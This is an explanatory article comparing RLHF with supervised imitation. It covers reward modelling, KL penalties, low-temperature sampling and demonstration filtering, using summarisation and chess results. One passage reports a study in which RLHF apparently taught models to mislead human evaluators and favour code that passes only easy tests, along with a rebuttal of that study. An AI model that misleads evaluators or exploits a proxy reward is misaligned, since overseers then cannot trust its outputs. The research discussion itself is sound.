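# Why optimising a learned reward can produce better outputs than the demonstrations: RLHF compared with imitation

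## The training stages and what counts as surpassing a demonstration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. The simpler alternative is imitation, in which people write examples of good outputs and training makes the model more likely to write similar ones. RLHF usually begins with imitation and then moves on to the judgements. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI trained a model first on summaries that people had written and then on human comparisons. Evaluators preferred the model's summaries to the human ones, even though nobody had written those better summaries for it to copy.

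To explain why RLHF can produce better outputs than the demonstrations, we need to know what each training stage optimises and what "better than the demonstrations" means. The phrase has several meanings, and the same model can be better in one sense and worse in another.

### From demonstrations to an optimised policy

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. It answers by sampling from that distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing outputs is called a policy. The term is useful here because training only moves probability from some responses to others.

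*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the OpenAI result, used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. After filtering, the dataset had 123,169 posts, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. In one post, a twenty-year-old asks for advice about his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. The post is the prompt. His summary, which says that he is terrified and asks what to bring, is a demonstration, meaning a response by a person that the model is given to imitate. The demonstrators were Reddit users finishing off a post, which matters when judging a model that beats them.

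Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model to give high probability to the demonstrations:

maximise over π: E[ log π(y | x) ], with x ∼ ρ and y ∼ π_D(· | x)

Here ρ is the distribution of prompts, π_D is the demonstrators' distribution (how likely a person summarising x is to write y), and E is the average over both. The formula has no term for quality, so a careless demonstration counts as much as a careful one. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking the wrong synonym. The model SFT produces is the reference policy, π_ref.

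For the next stage people stop writing and start choosing. OpenAI's hired labellers read a post and two summaries of it and picked the better one. The summaries came from the SFT model, from later policies, from the original Reddit authors and from various baselines, and the labellers got through 64,832 comparisons in all. To turn such choices into a score, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward r and the chance of a preference depends only on the difference:

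P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards split the votes evenly. A lead of one point wins 73% of the time and a lead of two points 88%. The reward model is a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the learned reward r̂(x, y), and training fits it to the labellers' choices:

minimise over r̂: E[ −log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ) ]

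In this formula, y_w is the response the labeller chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and the average is over the comparisons. The loss for a single comparison is 0.13 if r̂ scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower.

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Stiennon and colleagues used that freedom to set the average score of the human summaries to zero. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would leave the fit unchanged. So if a summary of one post has a higher r̂ than a summary of another, the difference need not mean anything.

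The last stage trains the policy to score well:

maximise over π: E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with x ∼ ρ and y ∼ π(· | x)

The policy itself now generates the responses, whereas in SFT people wrote them. KL measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, again averaged over prompts, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy exploring, so that it does not collapse onto one kind of answer, and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights π_ref by an exponential of r̂/β, but in practice proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approaches it in small steps, sampling responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

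For the beach post, the SFT model's summary mentioned a date with a girl he had met a few days ago and asked what to bring and do. The summary after reward optimisation added that this was his first ever date, that it was tomorrow, that they were cycling, and that he was nervous and excited. (The researchers picked this post for being short, so it illustrates the change without proving much.)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats these three stages as the standard recipe of the period when ChatGPT appeared, and describes the many additions since. Developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and some train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. The examples for imitation have also changed. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, starts from about a million examples, most of them written by other language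 models. In such pipelines, a model can surpass its training examples without surpassing any person. The older experiments are less impressive as engineering, but they allow a cleaner study of the question.

### KL divergence and why its direction matters

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions P and Q over responses,

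KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summing over all y

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), measures how much more probable P makes a response than Q does, averaged on a log scale over responses drawn from P. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Swapping P and Q can change the value, so it isn't a true distance, although people often call it one.

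Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, and the optimised policy gives each with probability 0.5. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

Half of the policy's responses are now ones that the reference almost never gave. KL(π ‖ π_ref) weights responses by how often the policy gives them, so this change increases it greatly. KL(π_ref ‖ π) weights them by how often the reference gives them, so B contributes little to it.

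Now suppose the reference is evenly split between answers A and B, and the policy always answers A. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is log 2, or about 0.69. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite, because the policy assigns zero probability to B, which has probability one half under the reference.

RLHF penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref). The penalty is modest if the policy stops giving a response altogether, but infinite if it takes up a response to which π_ref gives zero probability. Maximising the SFT objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π_D ‖ π), which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything a demonstrator might write. A model trained by imitation therefore has to keep some probability on every demonstration, even the bad summaries, whereas reward optimisation can drop the bad ones. Stiennon and colleagues list this requirement among their criticisms of imitation.

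K denotes the value of KL(π ‖ π_ref). Practitioners often think of it as a limited allowance and try to gain as much reward as possible within it. OpenAI's larger summarisation model, with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained with β = 0.05 and ended at K = 14 nats. Over a 40-token summary that is 0.35 nats a token, so the tokens the policy wrote were, on a geometric average, about 1.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The penalty was a moderate 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a summary with a lead of that size is preferred about two times in three.

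### True quality, learned reward and approval

The optimiser maximises r̂, but its developers want true quality, r*, which is how good a response is by the standard that matters. Nobody can observe r* directly, only approval, which is the verdict of particular evaluators with whatever time and knowledge they have. The Bradley-Terry fit recovers the reward that explains those verdicts, and this equals r* only if the evaluators judge by the right standard and notice everything relevant to it.

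Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, make the same three-way split under different names, and their programming task shows how the three quantities can diverge. A program is truly correct if it passes every test in a suite of, on average, 34. Approval is the verdict of a student who has ten minutes to examine the program, and in a pilot such evaluators relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. For the training reward, the researchers replaced the learned model with a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. Optimising such a reward strongly favours programs that get the easy cases right and creates little pressure to handle the rest.

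Wen and colleagues also reported that RLHF made their models more convincing without making them more correct, but the evidence is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the question-answering task. The reward model's input left out the story that the questions were about, and the policy's input included so little of it that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. In the one setting they re-ran, they fixed this and switched to a newer model, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The dispute does not affect the definitions, but it leaves open how wide the gap between approval and quality grows in ordinary training.

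In the summarisation work, the researchers' own judgement served as r*. An earlier project on the same task had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers thought were fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and kept checking their work. On a subset of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labellers' approval was therefore about as good a proxy for a researcher's view of quality as another researcher's judgement would have been.

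The learned reward matched human preferences imperfectly and was biased towards length. When labellers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy that maximises r̂ will tend to pick up this bias. A rise in r̂ is therefore weak evidence that the policy has surpassed the demonstrations, because training is designed to raise r̂ whatever happens to r*.

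### The average, matched and best demonstration

Suppose r* were settled. One would still have to say which demonstration the model is supposed to beat. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give two formal answers. They study simulated robots and Atari games, where a demonstration is a record of someone attempting the task and its return is the total reward along the way, with later rewards counting for less. For single responses to prompts the return is just r*(x, y). Let J(π) be the average true quality of a policy's responses, and let (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m) be the m demonstrations. The policy exceeds the average demonstration if

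J(π) > (1/m) · Σᵢ r*(xᵢ, yᵢ)

and it exceeds the best demonstration if

J(π) > maxᵢ r*(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Both bars apply to the policy's typical output, which has to be better than the demonstrators' typical output to clear the lower bar and better than the best output any demonstrator produced to clear the higher one.

Work on language models mostly uses neither. It compares the model's response with the matched demonstration, the one a person wrote for the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues measure how often evaluators prefer the policy's summary to the Reddit author's summary of the same post, and the policy clears this bar if the share is above one half. Writing y_D for the matched demonstration, and leaving ties aside, the condition in terms of true quality is

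P( r*(x, y) > r*(x, y_D) ) > 1/2

The win rate against matched demonstrations can disagree with the comparison of averages in either direction, because it counts each win equally, regardless of size. Take ten posts and a policy whose summaries all have a true quality of 5. If six of the human summaries are worth 6 and four are worth 1, the human average is 4, so the policy beats the average demonstration but loses to the matched demonstration on six posts. If instead six are worth 4 and four are worth 10, the policy wins on six posts but falls short of the human average, which is now 6.4. The following sections therefore keep the three bars separate and specify which one each result concerns.

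A policy that matches or beats its demonstrators on average may still fall below the standard that a particular demonstrator had in mind on a given occasion. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to much of imitation learning in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, and prefer to require improvement on every measure at once. A simulated lunar lander that comes down both closer to the pad and more smoothly than the demonstration is better however one weighs the two. Summaries are seldom this easy to compare, because one may cover more of the post but get a detail wrong, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether that is an improvement.

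The best-demonstration bar makes sense for a video game, where all the demonstrations attempt the same thing and the score is directly available. It fits text badly. Finding the best of 123,169 summaries means comparing summaries of different posts, which requires an absolute scale. Comparisons within a post cannot provide one, for the reason given above about constants. Stiennon and colleagues did collect ratings from 1 to 7, but the human summaries already received a 7 for overall quality 23% of the time, so no policy could exceed the best demonstration on that scale.

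One can also compare the model with people instead of with their individual outputs. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model's average reward is higher than that of the best single expert who contributed to its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) keeps that criterion but lets each expert see different inputs. Meeting it is harder than beating the average demonstration and usually much easier than beating the best one. In chess, which Zhang and colleagues use, a middling player occasionally plays a brilliant game, so a model can be stronger than every player in its training data and still not typically play as well as the best game it learned from.

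## What imitation converges to, and how it can still beat its demonstrators

With enough demonstrations and a flexible enough model, SFT reproduces the demonstrators' distribution, including their bad responses, so the model is on average exactly as good as they are. The main ways to do better are to change how the model samples responses or which demonstrations it learns from.

### Why a perfect imitator only equals the average

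SFT amounts to minimising KL(π_D ‖ π) because, for a given prompt, its objective splits into two parts:

E[ log π(y | x) ] = −KL(π_D ‖ π) − H(π_D), with y ∼ π_D(· | x)

Here H(π_D) = −Σ π_D(y | x) · log π_D(y | x) is the entropy of the demonstrators' distribution, which measures how varied their responses are. Training cannot change this entropy, so it can raise the left-hand side only by lowering the KL divergence, which reaches zero only when π = π_D.

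Suppose that people who summarise the beach post write one of four summaries:

| Summary | True quality r* | Demonstrator probability |
|---|---|---|
| A: gets the facts wrong | 0 | 0.30 |
| B: accurate but vague | 1 | 0.40 |
| C: includes the main details | 2 | 0.25 |
| D: complete and clear | 4 | 0.05 |

Their average quality is 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.1. A perfect imitator writes the same summaries with the same probabilities, so it also averages 1.1. It beats the matched demonstration 34% of the time, loses 34% of the time and otherwise ties, because the two summaries are independent draws from the same distribution. The imitator writes D one time in twenty, and nothing in its training makes D more frequent.

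An imperfect imitator might happen to be better than its demonstrators, though the closer the imitation, the less room there is for this. Put true quality on a scale from 0 to 1. For one prompt, the difference in average quality is

J(π) − J(π_D) = Σ ( π(y | x) − π_D(y | x) ) · r*(x, y), summing over all y

The difference is largest if every response that π makes more likely is worth 1 and every response that it makes less likely is worth 0. It then equals the total amount of probability that has moved, which statisticians call the total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, this distance is at most √(KL/2). The same argument works in the other direction, so

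| J(π) − J(π_D) | ≤ √( KL(π_D ‖ π) / 2 )

The bound also holds for averages over many prompts. If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the two averages differ by at most 0.1, which is 0.4 points on the four-summary scale of 0 to 4, so the model must average between 0.7 and 1.5. The bound is much weaker for long responses, because the divergences at each token add up. Even 0.05 nats a token comes to 2 nats over a 40-token summary. The bound is then 1, so it no longer limits how far apart the averages can be on the scale.

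Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give a similar bound using a different measure, the Hellinger distance. If the model can represent the demonstrators' distribution, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling them halves it. Collecting more demonstrations of the same quality therefore brings the model closer to 1.1 but not beyond it.

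### Three faults of the likelihood objective

Stiennon and colleagues find three faults in the likelihood objective, two of which came up earlier: it does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones, and it makes the model cover bad demonstrations. As an example of the first, suppose that demonstrators write "happy" and "glad" equally often, and a model writes "happy" 90% of the time. The KL divergence at that word is 0.51 nats, although no reader would mind. Suppose that elsewhere the demonstrators always give the poster's age correctly, and the model gets it wrong one time in twenty. The KL divergence there is only 0.05 nats, so the objective penalises the choice of synonym about ten times as much as the false statement. With unlimited data and capacity the model would fix both, but a real model has to leave some errors in place, and the likelihood is a poor guide to which ones.

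In the four-summary example, imitating the bad demonstrations lowers average quality. A model that writes the worthless summary A only 1% of the time, and the other three proportionally more often, has an average quality of 1.56, well above the demonstrators' 1.1. But its KL divergence from them is 0.78 nats, compared with zero for a perfect copy, so further SFT would train it to write A more often.

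The remaining fault is that the model's own outputs drift away from the training distribution. During SFT, the model predicts each next token from text that a person wrote. When it answers a prompt, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and that text may be unlike anything it saw in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Misjudging which errors matter and drifting off course do harm only when the imitation is imperfect, so fixing them would bring the model up to the demonstrators' average but no higher. Even a perfect imitator stays at that average because it has to cover the bad demonstrations too.

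### Compounding errors

Drift has the longest history of the three, mostly in robotics. A car trained on a person's driving makes a small steering error, sees the road from an angle the person never drove at, and steers even worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound the resulting harm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, and each step of a T-step task carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the gap.

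*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the worst-case loss grows with the square of the number of steps. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and in the worst case the learner loses that step and every step after it. With 40 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand per step, it loses about 0.8 steps on average. If it could recover immediately from each error, it would lose 0.04.

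Ross and colleagues get linear growth by letting the learner act and asking the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. They add the answers to the training data, retrain and repeat, a method they call DAgger. The learner's total performance then falls short of the expert's by roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single error can reduce performance if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows in proportion to T.

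It is uncertain how much of this applies to text. A common pessimistic argument, made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in 2023, is that if each token is wrong with probability e, a response of n tokens is error-free with probability (1 − e)^n. At e = 0.01, only 37% of 100-token responses would be error-free. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this calculation holds only if errors are independent, but a language model can use all the text it has already written, and its error rate sometimes falls as the response gets longer.

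*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenges the quadratic result on theoretical grounds. Behaviour cloning is the robotics name for plain imitation. The older analysis counted wrong steps, but language models are trained on the likelihood of the whole response, which controls the probability that the response goes wrong anywhere. If the whole response receives a single bounded grade, and the model can represent the demonstrators' distribution, the guaranteed limit on how far the model falls short of the demonstrators does not grow with length. A summary that a labeller grades once meets the first condition. Foster and colleagues show that if rewards accumulate at every step, the shortfall can again grow with the square of the length when demonstrators vary their behaviour, as human writers do.

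The second condition is harder to meet, because no model represents human writing exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues study that case and find that length matters again. Suppose the best available model is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrators. Next-token training can then settle on a model whose squared distance is of order ε² times the number of tokens, up to a ceiling. They prove that every objective that sums per-token losses has this weakness in the worst case.

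Experiments with language models also give mixed results on whether errors compound. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch caused a limited loss of quality, which did not grow as the preceding text got longer. The models could often recover from a bad opening. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found clearer signs of compounding on a bookkeeping task. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

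To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less vulnerable, but models that reason at length before answering were mostly unaffected. Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training is responsible. This is plausible because careless people write texts with several errors, so a text that already has one error is more likely to contain another later on, and a perfect imitator would reproduce that pattern.

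Reward optimisation trains the policy on its own responses, so it can correct this kind of drift, and some of its advantage over SFT may well come from this. But correcting drift can only bring an imitator back to the level of its demonstrators, so it cannot explain how a model outperforms them.

### Low temperature as a vote among demonstrators

An imitator need not sample from the distribution it has learned. Developers usually sharpen it with a setting called temperature, τ:

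π_τ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the model samples normally. Lower values favour responses that were already common, and close to zero the model always gives the most common one. In practice models apply the temperature to one token at a time, so they find the most common response only approximately. The equal-average result does not apply when τ < 1, because the sharpened policy is not a copy of π_D.

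In the four-summary example, sharpening lowers the average value slightly, from the demonstrators' 1.1 to 1 near τ = 0, where the model always writes B. Against matched demonstrations, B wins as often as it loses, because it beats A 30% of the time and loses to C or D 30% of the time. Sharpening eliminates D, the complete summary, because the demonstrators rarely wrote it, whereas reward optimisation favours D for its quality.

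Low temperature helps when the most common response is also a good one. Zhang and colleagues worked out when lowering the temperature is enough for a model to beat the best single expert in its data, which they call transcendence. In their setting, one of k experts, picked uniformly at random, answers each prompt. A model with unlimited data learns the average of the experts' distributions, so at normal temperature (τ = 1) its average quality is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

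Now suppose that each expert gives the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six wrong answers at random, so each wrong answer has a 10% probability. Sampling normally, the imitator is right 40% of the time, but near τ = 0 it is almost always right, because lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the experts. If the experts had instead shared a misconception and given the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the imitator would almost always give that answer near τ = 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator sampled at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert exactly when the most common answer is better, on average, than that expert's answers. Even an imitator trained on a single expert can outperform that expert this way, provided that the expert's mistakes are random.

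Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from Lichess, which has records of about a billion games from January to October 2023. The models were given neither the board nor the rules. For each model, they removed games by players above a certain rating, then measured the model's own rating in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. With τ near 0, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at roughly 1450 to 1500. A player rated 450 above an opponent can expect to score about 93%, so the model limited to 1000 was far better than anyone it had learned from. At normal temperature the advantage disappeared.

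The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In games by the 1000-rated model against Stockfish's lowest level, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning after each move from 38% to 40% on average, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players usually choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

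The model trained only on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data were not varied enough. Voting cannot remove errors that the players share. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random blunders added, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the stronger group's moves, though they could measure it only in common positions, such as openings. They also say the experiment gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

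The 2025 follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, reproduced the effect with facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but only about 20% at normal temperature.

The same work drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every prompt. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each give answers that score 0.9 in their own field and 0.3 in the other's. Half of the prompts concern law and half medicine, and each expert writes 90% of the answers in their own field. Either expert would average 0.6 answering every prompt. A perfect imitator averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, even at normal temperature. This is better than either expert would do alone, but only equal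 to the average demonstration. Much of the breadth that makes language models impressive may come from combining specialists' knowledge in this way. In the experiments, when there were enough specialists and they kept mostly to their subjects, the model answered almost every question correctly even though each specialist knew only 1% of the facts.

Other questions combined two facts known to different specialists, so no expert could answer them. The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The equal-average result does not cover this case, because nobody had demonstrated answers to these questions.

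The evidence from ordinary writing is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues found that their summarisation models did best at very low temperature, and they used temperature zero in the final human evaluations. Even so, evaluators preferred summaries from an SFT model with about 13 billion parameters to those written by the Reddit posters only 43% of the time.

On news articles, however, one imitator beat its demonstrations. T5, a model that Google had fine-tuned on news summaries, scored 5.92 out of 7 for overall quality, while the human summaries scored 5.54 at almost the same length. T5 generated its summaries by searching for high-probability text, which has a similar effect to lowering the temperature. OpenAI's model, trained on the same human summaries, scored 5.40.

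The human summaries of news were easy to beat. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, or an estimated 5.68 after a correction for length. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred those sentences to the human summary. In 13 the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. Both flaws probably arose because the summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. An imitator cannot easily predict which outside fact an editor will add, so a search for the most probable text would tend to leave such additions out. The flaws varied enough between summaries for low-temperature imitation to help, but it would still reproduce an omission that most writers make.

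### Filtering the demonstrations

When good responses are rare, another option is to delete the bad ones before training. If the developers keep only summaries worth at least 2, the imitator learns to write C 83% of the time and D 17%, and its average quality rises from 1.1 to 2.33. If they keep only D, it averages 4, but this discards 95% of the demonstrations. Both policies beat the average demonstration, and both are still trained with ordinary SFT.

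OpenAI's summarisation data had gone through a crude version of this. Stiennon and colleagues dropped more than half of 287,790 posts because the summary was too short or too long, contained profanity or began with a word such as "Edit". Their reward model later scored the removed summaries more than half a point lower on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a summary with a half-point lead would be preferred in about 62% of comparisons. So the π_D that their SFT model imitated was already somewhat better than the summaries Reddit users normally write.

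A filter like this is already a reward. Give each demonstration a weight w(x, y), equal to 1 if the developers keep it and 0 if they drop it. Training on what remains means

maximise over π: E[ w(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], with x ∼ ρ and y ∼ π_D(· | x)

and for each prompt with at least one acceptable response, the solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_D(y | x) · w(x, y)

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats removing bad samples as reward-weighted SFT. Ordinary SFT is the special case in which every demonstration has a reward of 1. The weights can also be graded, so developers don't have to choose a cut-off. If each of the four summaries is weighted in proportion to its true quality, the imitator averages exactly 2.0.

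The equal-average result therefore also holds for filtered imitation. The model still converges to the average of the data it trains on, and those data are better because someone judged them. The judgement adds information that the likelihood of the original demonstrations lacks, since that likelihood depends only on how often people write a response. The judgement can also be wrong. If vague summaries were judged to be good and kept, the model would learn to write vague summaries.

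The judge can be a learned filter instead of a person. *Trust Functions* (2026) applies this idea to strategy games, where a small language model provides demonstrations for larger ones and the filter selects which of its answers they imitate. Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 38.1 when it imitated all the answers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 44.1 when it imitated only the answers the filter selected. The researchers then used each student as the teacher of a larger one, filtering at every stage. The final student did better than the same model trained on correct answers with an equal budget.

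Unlike in the four-summary example, most prompts in a real dataset have only one demonstration, so filtering out a bad summary usually removes the whole post from training. The model then has to infer from other posts what a good summary of that one would be. If people tend to summarise difficult posts badly, filtering removes a disproportionate share of them. Methods such as STaR and ReST avoid the shortage of good demonstrations by having the model generate responses and training it on the good ones, often for several rounds. These methods leave little distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning.

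Even a strict filter cannot give any probability to a response that the demonstrators would never write, and it needs a judgement of every response it sorts. A model that has learned to predict these judgements removes both limits, because it can score responses that nobody has written or judged.

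## How comparisons yield a reward that can rank outputs nobody demonstrated

A reward model learns which properties make people prefer one summary to another. It can therefore score a summary that nobody has written, and that summary can have more of those properties than any existing one. Comparisons reveal these properties better than demonstrations do, because a demonstration shows only what a person wrote, while a comparison shows which of two summaries is better and so gives the learner both a direction for improvement and an example of what to avoid.

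### What a single comparison changes

Return to the beach post, and suppose a labeller prefers summary B, which is accurate but vague, to summary A, which gets the facts wrong. An untrained reward model happens to score A at 0.4 and B at 0.1. Write Δ = r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) for the lead of the chosen response, which is −0.3 here. The Bradley-Terry model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(−0.3) = 0.43, and the loss is −log 0.43, or about 0.85. The slopes of the loss determine the correction:

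∂loss/∂r̂(x, y_w) = −(1 − σ(Δ)) and ∂loss/∂r̂(x, y_l) = 1 − σ(Δ)

Gradient descent therefore raises B's score and lowers A's by the same amount, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the wrong choice, 0.57. If the scores can be adjusted directly and the step size is 1, B's score rises to 0.67 and A's falls to −0.17. B then leads by 0.85, and the loss falls to 0.36.

Starting scores of 100.4 and 100.1 would have given the same loss and the same correction, since comparisons determine only differences in reward. This doesn't harm policy optimisation, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes every policy's average reward on that prompt by the same amount.

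The size of the differences matters because the policy's objective weighs r̂ against β · KL. The model estimates size from how often labellers disagree, so a 73% majority for B implies a lead of one point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that labellers who never made mistakes would provide less information, because unanimous votes show only the order. Recovering the sizes also requires that mistakes follow the logistic formula and that there are enough votes to measure the majorities.

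So far the comparison has changed only the scores of A and B. It affects other responses because a reward model computes its scores from features that many responses share. Suppose it uses only two, the number of the post's main points that a summary covers and the number of factual errors:

r̂ = a · points + b · errors

| Summary | Points | Errors | True quality r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gets the facts wrong | 2 | 1 | 0 |
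| B: accurate but vague | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: includes the main details | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D: complete and clear | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose nobody has ever written D, so labellers compare only the other three. They prefer C to B 73% of the time, and C covers one more point, so a = 1. They also prefer B to A 73% of the time. B has one fewer point and one fewer error than A, so −a − b = 1 and b = −2. The model gives D a score of 4 and predicts that labellers would prefer it to C 88% of the time, which is correct. If the policy can produce D, optimising the reward will make D more likely.

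A real reward model is a neural network that learns its own features, but it generalises on the same principle.

### Why inferring a reward from demonstrations leads back to the demonstrator

What people write also reflects what they value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover a reward from their demonstrations by searching for one under which their behaviour would be optimal, or close to it. Skalse and colleagues calculated how much unlimited amounts of various kinds of data could reveal about a reward. Demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator leave more possible rewards open than almost any other kind of data. Demonstrators who make mistakes reveal more, as long as their mistakes follow a known rule. A common assumption is that the probability of a response grows exponentially with its reward, so that π_D(y | x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)). The reward is then the logarithm of the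 response's frequency, plus a constant.

In the original example, the demonstrators wrote A 30% of the time, B 40%, C 25% and D 5%. With A's reward set to zero, the rule gives B 0.29, C −0.18 and D −1.79. D is the best summary but gets the lowest reward, because people seldom manage to write it. Labellers who compared D with B would choose D 95% of the time. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators rarely fit such rules exactly, and the rule fails badly when good responses are hard to write.

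Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, applied IRL to language models. They look for the reward whose optimised policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. That policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), so if the reward model is flexible enough, the solution is

r̂(x, y) = β · log( π_D(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

and the optimised policy is π_D again. During training, their algorithm raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers that of a response sampled from the current policy. This resembles learning from a preference pair, except that the demonstration always wins, even if the policy's response is better.

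The method can still imitate better than SFT when data is limited. Li and colleagues report that it raised a model's average score on a public leaderboard from 59.47% to 61.03%. They also trained models on only the preferred responses from a preference dataset. The SFT model gave higher probability to the rejected responses, which were not in its training data, than to the preferred ones, while the IRL methods did the reverse. But the method still maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, so better imitation brings the policy closer to the demonstrators' average.

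An older result shows what extra information would let IRL overcome this limit. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, start from an algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Without knowing the weights, the algorithm finds a policy whose average features closely match the expert's. The two policies then earn almost the same reward whatever the weights are, so the learner can't do much better or worse than the expert.

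Syed and Schapire also assume we know whether more of each feature is good or bad. They then choose the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights. Copying the expert guarantees an advantage of zero, so the chosen policy does at least as well as the expert. If some policy is better than the expert on every feature, it beats the expert whatever the weights are.

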